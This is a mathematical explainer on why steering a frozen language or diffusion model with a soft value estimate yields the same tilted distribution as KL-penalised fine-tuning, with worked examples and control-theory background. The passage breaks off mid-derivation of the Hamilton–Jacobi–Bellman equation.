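# When steering a frozen model with a value estimate equals fine-tuning it

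## Background: two ways to make a model produce higher-reward outputs

A generative model is a neural network that defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, such as texts or images, from which users can sample. Training on a large body of data gives the model a broad distribution that reflects both the good and bad in the data. Developers usually want something narrower, such as answers that people find helpful or pictures that match their captions. If they can score a finished output with a number, called the reward, they have two ways to make the pretrained model (the base model) produce higher-reward outputs. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights until ordinary sampling gives the desired outputs. Steering leaves the weights frozen and changes the probabilities at each step of generation, using an estimate of the reward that the finished output will earn. Steering in this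 sense differs from prompting, which changes only the model's input. It also differs from adding activation vectors to the network's hidden states, which reaches only a restricted family of output distributions, as in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026).

Under certain conditions, ideal fine-tuning and ideal steering produce the same distribution of outputs, even though the two methods look quite different as engineering. These conditions come from stochastic control theory, the mathematics of how best to influence a random process.

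### Generation in steps, reward at the end

The running examples are a language model given the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue" and an image model given the caption "a red bicycle against a brick wall".

The language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The image model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise. Each denoising step draws a slightly cleaner image from a distribution that depends on the current one, until the image is finished.

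*Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* treats both a half-written answer and a half-denoised picture as the current state of a random process, in which the base model gives the probabilities of the next state. A language model starts from the user's prompt, whereas an image model starts from randomly drawn noise, and this difference will matter later.

For the answer about the sky, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the network to give the preferred answer the higher number. Image models have similar scores. In *RadAG*, Jeon and Kim (2026) steered a frozen image generator called FLUX.2-klein with an aesthetic score and with PickScore, a learned model of which pictures people prefer for a given caption. Other rewards don't depend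 on human taste. Examples are a program that checks a mathematical answer and a physical simulation of how tightly a molecule binds, which is used in protein design work reviewed in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

In all these cases, the score is for the finished output. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard setup for language models as giving one reward to the whole response and none to individual tokens. The sampler must therefore choose each token before the response has a score, which is why steering needs an estimate of future reward.

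### The penalised objective and its optimum

The obvious goal, maximizing the average reward, has a bad optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the best model under this goal puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or spreads it over a few outputs that tie. If one picture scored highest, a thousand requests for a red bicycle would all return it. Neither better exploration during training nor a perfect reward would fix this, because the goal does not include variety.

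The usual remedy is to charge the new model for departing from the base model. Write p(x) for the probability that the base model gives to a finished output x, and q(x) for the probability under some new model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-ratio of the two, taken over outputs of the new model:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log( q(x) / p(x) ) ]

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q gives probability to an output that has zero probability under p. It is asymmetric, so swapping q and p generally changes its value. For text, it splits into a sum over tokens, so a training program can apply the penalty at each token and add the reward at the end of the answer, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the usual arrangement.

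The KL-penalised objective for a reward r is then

J(q) = E_q[ r(x) ] − β KL(q ‖ p)

The temperature β sets how heavily the objective penalizes the new model for moving away from the base model, so a smaller β allows larger departures in exchange for higher reward. The same objective applies to the image model and to the language model, where everything is conditional on the prompt.

Its optimum has a closed form. Multiply the base probability of each output by exp(r(x)/β), then divide by a constant Z that makes the total equal to one:

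p⋆(x) = p(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z, where Z = E_p[ exp( r(x)/β ) ]

This is the tilted distribution. To see that it is optimal, take logarithms in the definition, which gives

log( q(x) / p⋆(x) ) = log( q(x) / p(x) ) − r(x)/β + log Z

Average both sides over outputs of q, multiply by β and rearrange:

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p⋆)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals p⋆. So the tilted distribution is the unique best choice, and its score is β log Z. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives essentially this proof for image models, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it separately for each prompt. The proof requires only that Z, the average reward and the divergences involved be finite, as *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*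 (2026) states.

To illustrate the tilt, suppose the language model can give only three answers about the sky: a curt one, a decent one and an excellent one.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Tilted, β = 5 | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Decent | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Excellent | 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At β = 1, the tilted distribution has an average reward of 1.02 and a penalty of 0.34, for a score of 0.68. The base model scores 0.40. A model that always gives the excellent answer gets the full reward of 2, but its penalty is log 10, about 2.30, so it scores about −0.30, worse than the base model. The table also shows that the method can't produce an answer whose base probability is zero, however high its reward, because the tilt multiplies the base model's probabilities.

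This optimum is the same whichever training method is used. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the formula holds for PPO, GRPO and DPO, three common algorithms for learning from rewards or preferences. But it depends on the KL penalty to the base model, which much current training omits. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large language models of 2026, left it out. The team training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to zero. For models trained this way, the tilted distribution is no longer the target, so the equality between steering and fine-tuning does not apply.

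### The tilt as Bayesian updating

The formula for p⋆ has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues argue that this Bayesian reading is the better way to understand reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The derivation starts from a reward that never exceeds zero, so that exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. Suppose r(x) is the log-probability that a text x is inoffensive, and β = 1. Bayes' rule then gives p(x) exp(r(x)) / Z as the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive, where Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive. Any reward with an upper limit can be shifted to meet the sign condition, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes Z by the matching factor and doesn't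 change p⋆.

On this reading, fine-tuning is variational inference, a standard technique that fits an adjustable distribution to a posterior that cannot be computed directly. The objective J(q) is, up to the factor β, a lower bound on log Z, and training raises the bound. Methods that change generation but not the weights correspond to the other main family of Bayesian techniques, which sample from the posterior without building an explicit model of it. Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates choosing a target from choosing a way to reach it, and developers can go wrong at either stage. If the reward does not match what people want, the target is wrong, and better training or steering will not fix it.

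### Why the formula is not yet a sampler

Computing p(x) exp(r(x)/β) for a finished answer x is easy, because the base model gives p(x) and the reward model gives r(x). Sampling is hard, because Z is a sum over every output the model could produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls the exact update computationally infeasible for this reason.

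One method avoids computing Z, but it requires knowing the highest possible reward, r_max. It draws an answer x from the base model, accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted answers follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the toy case at β = 1, this takes about four draws per accepted answer. Many more draws are needed when the base model rarely produces what the reward favours. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues gave a model the task of always including the word "WikiLeaks", which appeared in roughly one in 100,000 of its original outputs. Discarding the failures would take about 100,000 complete generations for each success.

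The sampler could instead correct each token's probability during generation, which would avoid discarding finished answers. The correct probability is proportional to the token's base probability times the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might continue from there. This average is the h-function, h, and V = β log h is the soft value. Before the first token, h equals Z. Reweighting each step by the exact h (Doob's h-transform) would make the language model sample from p⋆, and adding a corresponding correction to each denoising step would do the same for the image model. But computing h exactly is infeasible for a large model, because it requires the same enormous sum as Z.

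### What "equal" means

Steering equals fine-tuning in the sense that both produce the same output distribution at the optimum. A frozen model steered with the exact h and a fine-tuned model that reaches the maximum of J both give every possible answer x the probability p⋆(x). Uehara and colleagues make a similar point about diffusion models, writing that both approaches ideally aim at the same optimal procedure but differ in practice because they make different errors.

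Models with the same output distribution can have different weights. The steered model keeps its original weights, and even two fine-tuned networks that define the same distribution can differ in theirs. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning needs a training run for each new reward. Steering skips that run but needs extra computation for each output.

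Fine-tuning and steering fall short of the target in different ways. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent p⋆ with any setting of its weights. Korbak and colleagues prove that the best such network under the penalised objective is the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ p⋆). Steering with an imperfect value estimate has no such guarantee in general, because a wrong estimate at one step changes which states the sampler visits afterwards.

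By the identity J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p⋆), a fine-tuned model whose score is ε below the maximum has a KL divergence of exactly ε/β from the tilted distribution. A standard inequality, which Lu recalls, then bounds the total variation distance between the two distributions by √(ε/(2β)). This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. At β = 0.05, which Lambert mentions as the fixed setting in one open training codebase, a score shortfall of 0.001 guarantees that no event's probability is off by more than 0.1. With a shortfall of 0.1, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. A fine-tuned model can therefore come close to the best attainable score and still be some way from the distribution that exact steering would produce.

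## How a value function turns the base model into the tilted one

Halfway through an answer about the sky, there is no reward yet, only a range of endings that the base model might write. For a partial output s, the h-function is

h(s) = E_p[ exp( r(x)/β ) | s ]

where x is the finished output that the base model produces when it continues from s. The soft value V(s) = β log h(s) puts the same quantity in units of reward. A finished answer has no endings left to average over, so h(x) = exp(r(x)/β) and V(x) = r(x).

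### The stepwise rule and its proof

Let sa be the partial output s with the token a added. Every continuation of s begins with some next token, so one can average over the next token last, after averaging over everything that follows it:

h(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) h(sa)

The current value of the h-function therefore equals its average value after the base model samples the next token, although any single token can raise or lower it. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* calls this the martingale condition, because a martingale is a random quantity whose expected change is zero.

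Doob's h-transform multiplies the base probability of each token by the ratio of h after the token to h before it:

p⋆(a | s) = p(a | s) · h(sa) / h(s)

These new probabilities sum to one because the sum of p(a | s) h(sa) over all tokens is h(s), which cancels the denominator.

It remains to prove that a model sampling by this rule produces the tilted distribution. Let s₀ be the prompt, s₁ the prompt plus one token, and so on up to the finished answer s_H = x. The probability of x under the new rule is the product of its H steps:

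p(x) · [ h(s₁)/h(s₀) ] · [ h(s₂)/h(s₁) ] · … · [ h(s_H)/h(s_{H−1}) ]

Each h between the first and the last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product telescopes to p(x) h(x) / h(s₀). Since h(x) = exp(r(x)/β) and h(s₀) = Z, this equals p⋆(x). The result also holds for answers of different lengths, as long as there is a maximum length, because the marker that ends an answer counts as a token.

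The same cancellation works for a partial output s. The steered model reaches s with probability p(s) h(s)/Z, so h also measures how much more often the steered model reaches s than the base model does.

The argument is not specific to text. *D-DOIT* (2026) proves the same result for discrete diffusion models, which generate by revising a whole sequence of symbols over several denoising steps. Its proof works in the opposite direction, starting with complete paths of the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β)/Z. It then computes the probability of a single step under the reweighted paths, which contains the ratio of h-values. A random starting state adds a complication because the telescoped product has h(s₀) in the denominator. This is constant only if every run starts from the same state, as it does for a language model with a given prompt.

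The proof also uses only the facts that h is positive and equals its own average over the base model's next step. Steering with any other function g that has these properties gives each finished output x the probability p(x) g(x)/g(s₀), which is exactly the tilted distribution for the reward β log g(x). Such a g is a consistent value estimate, though possibly for the wrong reward.

### A two-token example

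Suppose the base model writes exactly two tokens, choosing each independently as A or B with equal probability. The final weights exp(r/β) are 1 for AA, AB and BA, and 5 for BB. With β = 1, the reward is 0 for the first three strings and log 5, about 1.61, for BB.

We compute h backwards from the end. After A, both endings have weight 1, so h(A) = 1. After B, the endings have weights 1 and 5, so h(B) = 3. At the start, h is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2.

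The first token is then A with probability 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 and B with probability 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. After A, the second token is still equally likely to be A or B. After B, it is A with probability 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 and B with probability 0.5 × 5/3 = 5/6.

| Output | Base model | Final weight | First step | Second step | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
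| AB | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1/6 | 0.125 |
| BB | 0.25 | 5 | 0.75 | 5/6 | 0.625 |

The direct formula gives the same probabilities, 0.25 × 5/2 = 0.625 for BB and 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125 for each of the others. A sampler that corrected only the second token would produce BB with probability 0.42, so most of the increase from 0.25 comes from correcting the first token, before any reward has been given.

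The same arithmetic covers hard constraints, where the final weight is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the h-transform for a language model whose output must obey a grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language. Here h(s) is the probability that the base model, continuing from s, ends with a valid text, and the stepwise rule is Bayes' rule applied to one token. The common method is cruder. The sampler masks any token that would make a valid ending impossible and renormalizes the rest. Suppose that of the four strings only AB is invalid. Masking allows A as the first token half of the time, then forces a second A, so AA gets probability 0.5 and BA and BB get 0.25 each. The base model's distribution over valid strings gives each of them 1/3. The h-transform reproduces this distribution because h(A) = 0.5 and h(B) = 1 make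 B twice as likely as A as the first token.

### Why the average reward is the wrong value

A simpler value function is the ordinary expected reward when the base model writes the rest of the response, E_p[ r(x) | s ]. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses this definition. At each token, its objective is the gain in this value minus a KL penalty for that token alone. The next-token distribution that maximizes this objective is the base probability times the exponential of the value, renormalized.

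In the two-token example, the expected reward is 0 after A and half of log 5, about 0.80, after B. The exponentials are 1 and √5 ≈ 2.24, so B comes first with probability 2.24/3.24, about 0.69 instead of 0.75. Even if the second step is exact, BB has probability 0.58. The probability of BA falls to 0.115 while that of AA rises to 0.155, although the two strings have the same reward and the same base probability. A tilted distribution gives two such strings equal probability at any β, so changing the temperature would not fix the error.

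The gap here is small because the rewards are close together relative to β. It becomes large for a reward of 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β = 0.1:

| Chance that the base model ends correctly | Exact h | exp(expected reward/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 221 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 11,014 | 148 |
| 100% | 22,026 | 22,026 |

The expected-reward rule steers too weakly where success is rare and too strongly where it is already likely. If the base model gives equal probability to two partial solutions, one hopeless and one with a 1% chance of success, exact steering makes the second 221 times as likely as the first, while the expected-reward rule leaves them almost equally likely. If the chances of success are instead 50% and 100%, exact steering makes the certain solution twice as likely as the other, while the expected-reward rule makes it 148 times as likely.

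The values in the exact column are nearly proportional to the chance of success once that chance exceeds a fraction of a percent. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that this happens for small β because a failure's weight becomes negligible compared with a success's. The reward then acts as a soft constraint, and the target approaches the base model's distribution over correct answers.

*Soft Policy Optimization* also gives the limits of the soft value V, which approaches the ordinary expected reward as β grows and the highest reward the base model can still reach as β shrinks to zero. In the two-token example, with the rewards held at 0 and 1.61, V after B is 0.84 at β = 10, 1.10 at β = 1 and 1.54 at β = 0.1. The expected reward is therefore a reasonable substitute for V when the KL penalty is heavy, although steering then changes the base model little.

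### The soft Bellman equation

Control theorists call an equation that gives the value of a state in terms of the values of the next states a Bellman equation. Taking logarithms in the averaging property of h produces one:

V(s) = β log Σ_a p(a | s) exp( V(sa)/β ), with V(x) = r(x) for finished outputs

The ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum over next actions. This one is called "soft" because it takes a smoothed maximum, weighted by the base model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the value for language models both as a recursion and as an average over complete endings, and notes that the recursion becomes standard dynamic programming as β goes to zero. In that limit, the maximum includes only tokens that have nonzero probability under the base model.

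The soft value also has a second meaning that links it to fine-tuning. V(s) is the highest score any new model could reach when continuing from a partial output s, where the score is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the model's continuations from the base model's. This is the previous section's result, that the best score is β log Z, applied to the rest of the answer. In the example, the best model after B picks B again with probability 5/6. Its average reward is 1.34 and its KL penalty is 0.24, so its score is 1.10, or log 3.

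The value must therefore include the penalty for future steps. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, makes this point about another shortcut, exponentiating the value of the best play without any penalty. In the example, the best reward is 1.61 after B and 0 after A, so this shortcut picks B first with probability 5/6, about 0.83. The correct probability is 0.75. The shortcut's result is too high because it assumes that steering later tokens carries no penalty. Using the base model's expected reward gave 0.69, which is too low because it assumes that later tokens will not be steered.

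Zhang's equivalence between the recursion and the average over endings assumes that the text so far and the chosen token determine the next state. Plain text generation meets this condition. An agent that calls a search engine or runs a program may not, because the tool's output can be random.

### The value function inside the logits

A language model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-to-one map to show that such a model can in principle represent a distribution like p⋆, which depends on the score of the whole answer, even though each logit depends only on the text so far.

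On one side of the map is an energy-based model, which gives every finished sequence a score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The tilted distribution is such a model, with the score log p(x) + r(x)/β. Blondel and colleagues divide the score into parts c(s, a), one for each token. If the reward arrives only at the end, its whole contribution goes to the last token. On the other side are the logits ℓ(s, a). The map adds to each token's own score the value of everything that could follow:

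ℓ(s, a) = c(s, a) + W(sa), where W(s) = log Σ_a ℯxp ℓ(s, a)

with W set to zero once the answer has ended. Their Proposition 1 proves that the map is invertible, that both models give every sequence the same probability, and that W at the prompt equals the log of the energy-based model's normalizing constant. The inverse just subtracts: c(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) − W(sa). Blondel and colleagues derive all this from the chain rule of probability, which writes the probability of a sequence as a product of next-token probabilities, and the soft Bellman equation falls out of the derivation.

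When the energy-based model is a tilted base model, the logits take a simple form:

ℓ(s, a) = log p(a | s) + V(sa)/β

The tilted model's logits are the base model's logits plus the soft value of the next state divided by β, up to a constant that the softmax removes. In the two-token example with β = 1, the base logits for the first token are −0.69 for both A and B. Adding V(B) = 1.10 raises B's logit to 0.41, while A's stays at −0.69.

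An ideal fine-tuned language model therefore contains the value function in its logits, even if training never involved a value function. Comparing its probabilities with those of the base model recovers the differences in value:

β log( p⋆(a | s) / p(a | s) ) = V(sa) − V(s)

Zhang proves this for two regression methods of fine-tuning, at every partial answer that the training data cover, if the network can represent the target and the fit is exact. The comparison gives only differences in V, but one finished answer fixes the absolute level, because V equals the known reward there. Zhang cautions that the log-ratios of a partly trained model need not satisfy the Bellman equation for its reward.

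Even a partly trained model is equivalent to the base model steered exactly for some reward. Let q be any language model that gives no probability to texts that the base model p rules out, and define g(s) = q(s)/p(s), the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the partial text s. The average of g(sa) over the base model's next token a equals g(s), so g is a consistent value estimate, and steering the base model with it reproduces q exactly. The corresponding reward for a full text x is β log( q(x)/p(x) ). If training stops early or goes wrong, this reward may differ from the one the developers chose.

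Blondel and colleagues tested the map on tiny synthetic language models, with vocabularies and sequences small enough to compute every normalizing constant exactly. They fitted an energy-based network, which takes the whole sequence as input, and an ordinary next-token network to the same data. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves were similar. The trained next-token network's logits closely matched the optimal energy-based scores only after the map was applied.

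These tests give little evidence about whether a large model can learn the right logits. Proposition 1 treats the logits as an unrestricted table with an entry for every possible text. A real network has to compute a token's immediate score and the value of all its futures from the preceding text alone, which Blondel and colleagues list as a limitation. They also bound how much errors in the logits can change the output distribution. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that training on next-token prediction is inherently short-sighted and leads to failures of planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective has the right minimum and that the difficulty is in reaching it.

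### Cheap in one direction, exponential in the other

The map is one-to-one, but its two directions require very different amounts of computation. Recovering the scores of a given sequence from a model's logits takes on the order of K × H operations, where K is the vocabulary size and H is the sequence length, because each position needs one sum over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and an answer of 100 tokens, that is on the order of 5 million operations, and the positions can be processed in parallel.

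Computing logits from scores takes on the order of K^H operations. The logit of the first token depends on the value of the text ending with that token, which depends on the values of all texts one token longer, and so on until every possible answer is included. This is the same sum of about 10^470 terms that made Z infeasible to compute.

Fine-tuning avoids the explicit conversion by searching for suitable logits with gradient descent. Steering can instead estimate h by sampling, because h is an average over the base model's own outputs. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates V at the prompt this way, by generating several answers with the base model, averaging their exponentiated rewards and taking the logarithm. The paper argues that the estimate's bias and variance stay under control in realistic conditions. However, the estimate can be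 far off when the base model rarely succeeds. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the true soft value is 0.54, but about 90% of the time ten sampled answers will all be wrong and the estimate will be 0. A steered sampler also needs such estimates at every step and for many candidate tokens, so practical methods usually train a network to predict them.

### Where the idea came from

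The ratio of h-values is much older than language models. In *Conditional brownian motion and the boundary limits of harmonic functions*, Doob (1957) multiplied the transition density of Brownian motion, the continuous random movement of a particle, by h at the new point divided by h at the old one. He was studying how functions behave near the boundary of a region, with no reward or controller. He required h to be positive but allowed its average after a step to be smaller than its present value, which is more general than we need here. The new probabilities may then sum to less than one, and the missing probability is the chance that a path ends early.

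Doob described a second way to generate the same paths, which is to draw an endpoint from the appropriate distribution and then draw a path conditioned to reach it. For the image model, this would mean drawing a finished picture of a red bicycle from the tilted distribution, then sampling a denoising path of the base model that ends in that picture. The h-transform produces the same distribution of paths without fixing the endpoint in advance.

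Control theorists derived the exponential average differently. Kappen's 2005 paper, *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, traces the underlying logarithmic transform to Schrödinger and its first use in control to Fleming in 1978. The paper considers a noisy dynamical system with a cost at the end and a quadratic cost for control along the way. The lowest expected cost from a state is −λ log ψ, where ψ is the average of exp(−cost/λ) over uncontrolled trajectories from that state. If reward is negative cost, λ is β and ψ is h. Physicists call such an average over all trajectories a path integral, and the noise acts as the temperature. The result holds only if the weight on the control cost in each direction is inversely proportional to the noise variance in that direction.

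In one of Kappen's examples, a particle drifts toward a wall with two openings. While the wall is far away, the optimal control steers toward the middle and leaves the choice of opening to chance. It steers to one side only near the wall. In another example, estimating ψ from 100,000 unguided trajectories produced errors in the estimated cost of up to about 6 for some starting points, because most trajectories hit the wall and contributed nothing. Guiding the samples along good routes and correcting their weights reduced the largest error to about 0.1 with only 100 trajectories. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes how roboticists later built learning and planning algorithms on Kappen's formulation.

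*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) gives the version closest to token-by-token generation. A controller can rescale the transition probabilities of a random process with discrete states, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The optimal probabilities are the original ones times the exponential of the negative future cost, renormalized. The Bellman equation is usually nonlinear because it contains a minimum over all actions, but here it is linear in the exponentiated value. If all other costs fall at the end, Todorov's finite-horizon equation is the averaging property of h.

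Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that costs 1 when it lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. Under optimal control, the coin still lands heads 27% of the time, and the total cost is 0.38, compared with 0.50 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for forcing tails every time. Todorov wrote that the discrete theory had no precursors, though he acknowledged earlier work on continuous systems, including Kappen's.

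In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to image models. They treat each denoising step of a pretrained model as one of Todorov's uncontrolled transitions, and fine-tuning as choosing how to reweight it. Sampling from the optimal reweighted step is generally intractable, so they train an ordinary denoising model to approximate the result. Sampling becomes easier when the steps are very small. Todorov showed that a controller of a continuous process can only shift the distribution of the random step, without changing its shape, and that certain discrete problems become this continuous problem as the time step goes to zero.

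## Diffusion models: conditioning as an added drift

A denoising step draws from a continuous range of slightly cleaner pictures, so a sampler can't list the outcomes and multiply each probability by h, as it can with next tokens. The h-transform still applies, and its form is simpler than for text. When the steps are small, reweighting their outcomes by h amounts to adding a drift to each step and leaving the noise unchanged.

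### A sampler as drift plus noise

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a quantity that moves partly by rule and partly at random:

dX = b(X, t) dt + σ(t) dW

For the image model, X is the list of numbers that make up the current picture, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished picture). The drift b is the velocity that the rule prescribes at X. W is Brownian motion, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A computer simulates the equation in short steps of length δ:

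X_next = X + b(X, t) δ + σ √δ ε

where ε is a fresh standard Gaussian draw for every number in the picture. The noise scales with √δ because independent random moves partly cancel. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, a drift of 2 moves the state by 0.02 in one step, while the noise typically moves it by 0.1. Over 100 steps the drift adds up to 2 and the noise only to about 1, so a push that is invisible in any single step can decide where the path ends.

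Training a diffusion model begins with real pictures and gradually adds noise until nothing recognisable remains. Generation runs this process backwards, and the reversed process is also an SDE. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give a common case, in which the noising process shrinks the picture toward zero while adding noise. Its reversal is

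dX = [ X/2 + ∇ log p_t(X) ] dt + dW

where p_t is the distribution of noisy pictures at time t. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. The gradient of log p_t, known as the score, is the only unknown part of the drift, and the network supplies it. An identity called Tweedie's formula, which Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, trace to work published in 1956, gives the score in terms of the average clean picture consistent with the noisy one. A network that learns to remove noise therefore learns the score as well.

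Many current image models use flow matching, a related method that trains the network to predict a velocity. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, write both kinds of sampler as one SDE with drift

b(x, t) = κ(t) x + ( σ(t)²/2 + η(t) ) ∇ log p_t(x)

where the training set-up fixes κ and η. The noise strength σ remains free. A sampler that adds more noise also follows the score more strongly, and the two changes cancel in the distribution of pictures at each time.

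### From reweighted steps to an added drift

Let h(x, t) be the average of exp(r/β) over the finished pictures that the base model produces from state x at time t. The stepwise rule multiplies the probability of moving from x to y by h(y, t+δ)/h(x, t). Under the base model, y is Gaussian with mean m = x + bδ and variance σ²δ in each coordinate.

In a short step, y stays close to x, so log h is nearly a straight line over the range that matters. Writing g for ∇ log h(x, t), the ratio of h-values is approximately a constant times exp( g·(y − x) ). The reweighted density of y is then proportional to

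exp( −|y − m|² / (2σ²δ) ) · exp( g·y )

Completing the square turns this into

exp( −|y − m − σ²δ g|² / (2σ²δ) )

times a factor that does not depend on y. The result is another Gaussian with the same variance, whose mean has moved by σ²δ g. Dividing that movement by the step length δ gives the added drift:

dX = [ b(X, t) + σ² ∇ log h(X, t) ] dt + σ dW

Since V = β log h, the added drift can also be written as (σ²/β) ∇V. The curvature of log h, which the straight-line approximation ignores, changes the variance of one step by an amount proportional to δ². There are 1/δ steps, so the total effect disappears as δ shrinks. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) obtains the same result for noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The noise covariance matrix then replaces σ², so the correction is largest where the noise is strongest and zero in any direction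 without noise.

When the steps are multiplied together, the intermediate h-values cancel, as with text. The steered model therefore gives a path from x₀ to a finished picture x its base probability times exp(r(x)/β)/h(x₀, 0). Because this factor depends only on the path's two ends, the steered model produces the tilted distribution for a given starting state and keeps the base model's proportions among paths that lead to the same picture.

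Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove the continuous result without taking a limit of small steps. Let M_t = h(X_t, t)/h(x₀, 0) be the weight that a base path has accumulated by time t. Because h equals its own average at later times, M has no drift of its own, and Itô's formula (the chain rule for SDEs) reduces its change to

dM = M σ ∇ log h · dW

Girsanov's theorem relates the probabilities of paths under two drifts with the same noise. It implies that reweighting paths by M gives W a drift of σ ∇ log h. Substituting this into the base SDE multiplies it by another σ, so the added drift is σ² ∇ log h. The proof requires a technical condition that keeps this drift from becoming too large too often.

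The theorem in *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* covers any consistent value estimate. With such an estimate, the added drift reproduces the ratio rule exactly over time intervals of any length.

### What the push costs

The same drift solves a control problem. Suppose that a controller may add any push u(x, t) to the base drift,

dX = [ b(X, t) + u(X, t) ] dt + σ dW

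and wants the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence of its paths from the base model's. Girsanov's theorem turns this divergence into an integral:

KL(steered paths ‖ base paths) = E ∫₀¹ |u|² / (2σ²) dt

A single step shows why. The steered and base steps are Gaussians with the same variance σ²δ, and their means are uδ apart. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, which is |u|²δ/(2σ²). Divergences of successive steps add up, and the sum becomes the integral. The objective is therefore

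E[ r(X₁) − (β/2) ∫₀¹ |u|²/σ² dt ]

Doubling the added drift quadruples the KL penalty, and the same drift incurs a larger penalty when the noise is weaker. The KL penalty therefore always meets the condition that Kappen had to impose on the control cost.

The controller cannot change the noise, because the penalty would be infinite. Doubling the variance of a step adds about 0.15 per coordinate to the KL divergence, however short the step is, so the total grows without limit as the steps get shorter.

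The penalty here applies to whole paths, but the objective that defines the tilted distribution penalizes only the change in finished outputs. The path divergence is never smaller than the output divergence. The two are equal when the paths leading to each output have the same distribution under the steered model as under the base model, which the h-transform ensures for a given starting state. The two objectives then have the same optimum, and their value there is V at the starting state. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, notes that this agreement can fail for other divergences, which do not split into a sum over steps as the KL divergence does.

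### How the logarithm makes the equation linear

Let V(x, t) be the highest score that any controller can obtain from state x at time t. Over a short interval, the best controller balances the gain in V against the cost of its push. This gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous counterpart of the Bellman equation:

∂V/∂t + max over u of { (b + u)·∇V + (σ²/2) ΔV − β|u|²/(2σ²) } = 0

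with V(x, 1) = r(x). Here Δ is the sum of the second derivatives, and its term accounts for the effect of the noise on the average of V. The expression in braces is a downward-opening parabola in u, with its peak at u = (σ²/β) ∇V. Inserting this push leaves

∂V/∂t + b·∇V + (σ²/2) ΔV + (σ²/(2β)) |∇V|² = 0

The squared gradient makes the equation nonlinear and hard to solve. Now substitute V = β log h. The first derivatives become β∇h/h, and the second derivatives become

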